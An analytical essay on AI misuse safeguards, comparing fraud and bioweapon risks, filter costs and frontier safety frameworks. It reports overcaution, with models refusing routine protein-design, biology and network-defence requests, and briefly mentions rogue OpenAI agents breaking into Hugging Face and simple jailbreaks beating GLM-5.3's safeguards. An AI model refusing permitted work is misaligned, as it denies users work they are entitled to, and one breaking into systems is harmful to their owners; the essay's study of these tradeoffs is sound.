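Nobody has measured *k* for biological weapons. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards to remove nearly all the risk that AI added, which suggests that effort spent on biological safeguards reduces risk substantially. But those safeguards included screening of DNA orders, which AI developers don't control. The leading companies have also already built their main biological filters, so further effort may reduce risk much less than the initial work did.

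For fraud, a developer could measure *k* by experiment. It could require phone verification for a random half of new accounts and count how many in each half were later found running scams. If it found 1,000 in the unverified half and 850 in the verified half, the check probably reduced scam accounts by about 15%. The developer wouldn't know how many of the missing scammers had gone to a rival, but it would learn far more about fraud than anyone could learn about pandemics from a similar experiment.

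### Safeguards against people who want money

The criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention, which tries to make a particular crime less attractive without changing the people who might commit it. He and Derek Cornish sorted its methods into five groups: increase the effort, increase the risk to the offender, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. AI developers can do most about effort and risk, while banks have more control over the rewards.

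Closing accounts makes misuse take more effort. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought Twitter accounts from 27 underground sellers and used what they learned to help Twitter disable millions more. Just afterward, about 90% of the accounts they bought no longer worked on delivery. Two weeks later the figure was a little over half, so the sellers were already adapting. Bans work best when the developer keeps issuing them.

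Takedowns of criminal markets show the same pattern. Attacks by services that knock websites offline recovered within weeks of a police operation, and drug markets on the dark web recovered within a few months of a large operation in 2014. The effects may last longer when an operation also makes criminals afraid of exposure. In 2017, Dutch police secretly ran the Hansa drug market for about a month before closing it. Van Wegberg and Verburgh found in *Lost in the Dream?* (2018) that many Hansa sellers who moved to another market changed their names and encryption keys, giving up the reputations they had built.

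Payments are often the weakest point of a profit-driven crime. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of them. A spammer can register a new web address in minutes, but finding a new bank takes much longer. AI developers can't close merchant accounts, but they can tell banks about accounts that scammers mention in conversations with a model. Cryptocurrency has made targeting payments less effective than it was in 2011.

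Safeguards against profit-seekers don't have to be perfect. The hypothetical gang discussed earlier made $55,000 a month with AI and $10,000 without it, so AI would not be worth using if bans and delays cost the gang more than $45,000 a month. But if it could make $50,000 a month with an unrestricted model, the gang would switch to that model once the safeguards cost it more than $5,000 a month.

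### Safeguards against people who want mass death

Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may accept any expense, effort or risk he can manage, so a developer has to keep him from getting the capability at all. A filter that is good enough to limit fraud may be inadequate for this. If a filter blocks 90% of requests, a scammer who needs a thousand answers must send about ten thousand requests, but an attacker who needs one crucial answer and can try 20 independent ways of asking has an 88% chance of getting it.

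A plotter who needs sustained help is easier to stop. If he needs help with ten separate steps, and monitoring detects each request half the time, he has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing undetected. The chance is probably higher in practice, because a way of disguising requests that works once is likely to work again. Even so, linking a user's conversations and banning him quickly may reduce the risk more than raising the refusal rate on any single question.

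Developers can deny the capability without making models refuse most biology questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Models would refuse to give general users a very narrow set of information, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens or avoid DNA screening. Verified scientists could get help with riskier research, including general methods of engineering viruses, and everyone could ask about the rest.

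Verifying users protects less well against mass killers than against thieves, because being traceable deters someone who hopes to enjoy the money but not someone who expects to die. Verification also can't exclude everyone with bad intentions. For example, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a US Army biodefense researcher who would have passed almost any check.

### What filters cost legitimate users

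Measured rates of wrongful refusal vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design questions, written in sets of three that differed mainly in the protein involved. When the protein was an ordinary human one, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Most of the other models refused less than 7%.

Stricter filters didn't always improve safety. Opus 4.5 had refused only 32.9% of the harmless questions, and both versions refused every question in the most dangerous group. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless questions, 81.7% of the most dangerous group, and all of a separate set of openly harmful requests. Some of Grok's answers to the most dangerous group may have been appropriate, since those questions still described legitimate research.

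Some wrongful refusals happen because filters respond to vocabulary. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a request to produce a protein identifiable as a toxin only from its attached sequence. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination of model and software refused the routine tasks more often. The routine tasks contained a lot of risky-sounding language, so most biologists would meet fewer refusals.

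Better filters can reduce the problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's early classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam but 26% of those in a graduate-level one, and that larger classifiers generally wrongly blocked fewer questions. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening tool for genome-editing plans that refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts its true error rate on similar plans below about 1%. But those plans came from fixed templates, and scientists word their requests less predictably.

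Defenders of computer systems face similar obstacles. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending networks in a competition. Models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. They refused more often when students said they had permission. The models date from 2024, so current rates may differ.

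#### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea of the tradeoff. The model's biological safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused and 4.7% of harmless ones. If one request in a million came from a plotter, the safeguards would block about 57,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one they blocked. At $10 of lost time per wrongful refusal, those refusals would cost about $570,000. If each dangerous request had even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that cost $25 trillion, blocking it would be worth $25 million.

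A fraud filter with the same accuracy would do much worse. If one request in a thousand came from a scammer, the filter would block about 57 harmless requests for each scam, which would cost $570. Victims of the hypothetical gang lost an average of $100 per conversation. The filter would therefore cost more than it saved, even if every scammer it blocked gave up.

The dollar amounts and the shares of bad requests are invented, and error rates in everyday use are probably lower than in the tests. But severity still gives developers a good reason to tolerate more false alarms in biology. For fraud, they would usually do better to look for patterns across many accounts than to block individual requests.

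#### Privacy

Looking for those patterns requires developers to keep and examine users' conversations, most of which have nothing to do with crime. Verification also burdens legitimate users. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Claude found a security flaw in his own product and then stopped helping. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to wait several business days, submit an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that he finished the work with GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, and notes that Anthropic's rules allow research on one's own systems. This is one angry user's account, but companies with valuable secrets also worry about handing over data. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*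 (2026) reports that the security firm Crowdfense looks for software flaws only with models on its own machines, so that the findings never leave its network.

### What one developer can achieve

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leading American models declined to analyze the data from the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, instead. Bianco writes in *The safety penalty* (2026) that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, and argues that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them.

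Some models have weak safeguards against misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. In biology, Weidener and colleagues found that three models, including Mistral Large 3, refused only one in 75 openly harmful requests.

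A safeguard is less valuable when people can switch to an unrestricted model, but it can still prevent harm. If a group of criminals would do $100 million of damage with one company's model, and 80% of them would switch to another that is three quarters as useful, blocking them prevents $40 million of damage. People still go to some trouble to evade Anthropic's location controls, which suggests that its models offer them something the alternatives don't.

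Safeguards also delay attackers, which gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic announced its first model that could build sophisticated attacks autonomously five months before Fasano and colleagues published their findings on GLM-5.3. In the meantime, Project Glasswing let invited defenders look for flaws in important software. The delay is most useful if people fix those flaws, so a developer that blocks defenders as well as attackers wastes some of it.

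OpenAI tries to avoid this with a program it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Vetted defenders get fewer refusals, although OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI also argues against limiting these abilities to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Wider access helps more defenders but gives attackers more accounts to steal, so OpenAI requires stronger login security from users of its most permissive models.

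Rules for the whole industry could achieve more. When West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the 1960s, thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to impose security requirements on both developers and services that host AI models. Such requirements could cover many users of open-weight models, but not a gang that runs one on its own computers.

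### Five changes to the frameworks

The table lists five possible changes. Those marked "Inference" follow from the evidence on attackers and harms and don't come from a particular author, though others may have proposed them too.

| Change | Who proposes it |
|---|---|
| Publish likelihood estimates and the maximum acceptable risk | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
| Include motives and attempt rates in threat models | The Frontier Model Forum for motives; Murray and colleagues for attempt rates |
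| Set thresholds for aggregate harm | Inference, with a partial precedent in Meta's 2025 framework |
| Revise safeguards when base rates move | Inference, with a partial precedent in Google's framework |
| Use separate tracks for frequent and catastrophic harm | Frontier Model Forum for tiers; inference for public reporting on frequent harm |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, giving both a probability and a severity. A company might promise, for example, to keep the yearly chance that its models contribute to more than 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10,000. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit. A published limit would let outsiders notice if a company quietly relaxed it. It would also help explain changes in what a policy covers. For example, Anthropic removed references to cyber operations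 from its policy in February 2026, and GovAI found no stated reason.

The main objection is that such numbers would look more precise than they are. A company could address this by publishing a range and saying which evidence would change it. Even a range from 0.01% to 1% is more informative than "very low". Companies may also fear that a court would use the numbers against them.

Developers can estimate how often people attempt common crimes by reviewing a random sample of conversations. If reviewers found 20 scams in a sample of 100,000, and users held a billion conversations a month, about 200,000 conversations a month would involve scams, with a likely range of 120,000 to 310,000. Unlike published case studies, a random sample doesn't favor unusual cases. Reviewers would still miss scams that look innocent, and they wouldn't find enough people planning mass murder in any practical sample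 to estimate their number.

A threshold for aggregate harm could use the same sample. For instance, a developer could promise to strengthen its fraud safeguards if the estimated number of scam conversations doubled within a year. The developer wouldn't have to prove how much money each conversation cost a victim, which is the main practical problem with a threshold in dollars. The Forum's concern about risk creep suggests a similar total across companies, but competitors would have to share their figures.

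Serious biological plots have occurred about once every 42 years. At that rate, the chance of two within five years is less than 1%, so a second plot in that time would be a good reason to tighten safeguards, once developers had checked that police hadn't simply become better at finding plots. A decade without a plot would be a poor reason to loosen safeguards, because it is likely even if the true rate has doubled. Fraud is common enough that developers can quickly detect a rise or fall in its rate.

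The Forum says sorting risks by severity lets companies match resources to likelihood and impact. Most large developers already handle frequent harms separately but publish far less about that work. They could report estimated attempts, wrongful refusals and failed safeguards for each common harm on a separate track, without making any of them grounds for stopping a release.

### The case for narrow frameworks

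A capability threshold is useful only if some models are below it. Every widely used chatbot can write a persuasive message, so all of them would meet a threshold for helping scammers, and a developer couldn't use it to decide which release needed extra care. Models still differ in whether they could replace a rare weapons expert, so a threshold for that ability is useful.

Expensive commitments also give companies a reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic saw this problem in its original policy. More thresholds would create more of these temptations and divide the attention of the senior leaders who make release decisions, while companies still carry out much of their existing frameworks poorly.

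AI is also such a general technology that a framework covering every misuse would have to deal with most of human life.

These are strong arguments against holding back a model because people might use it for fraud, but much weaker ones against publishing likelihoods or measuring common misuse, since neither requires restricting a model's release. They also don't justify leaving out cyberattacks, where models differ greatly in ability and a single attack can do billions of dollars of damage.
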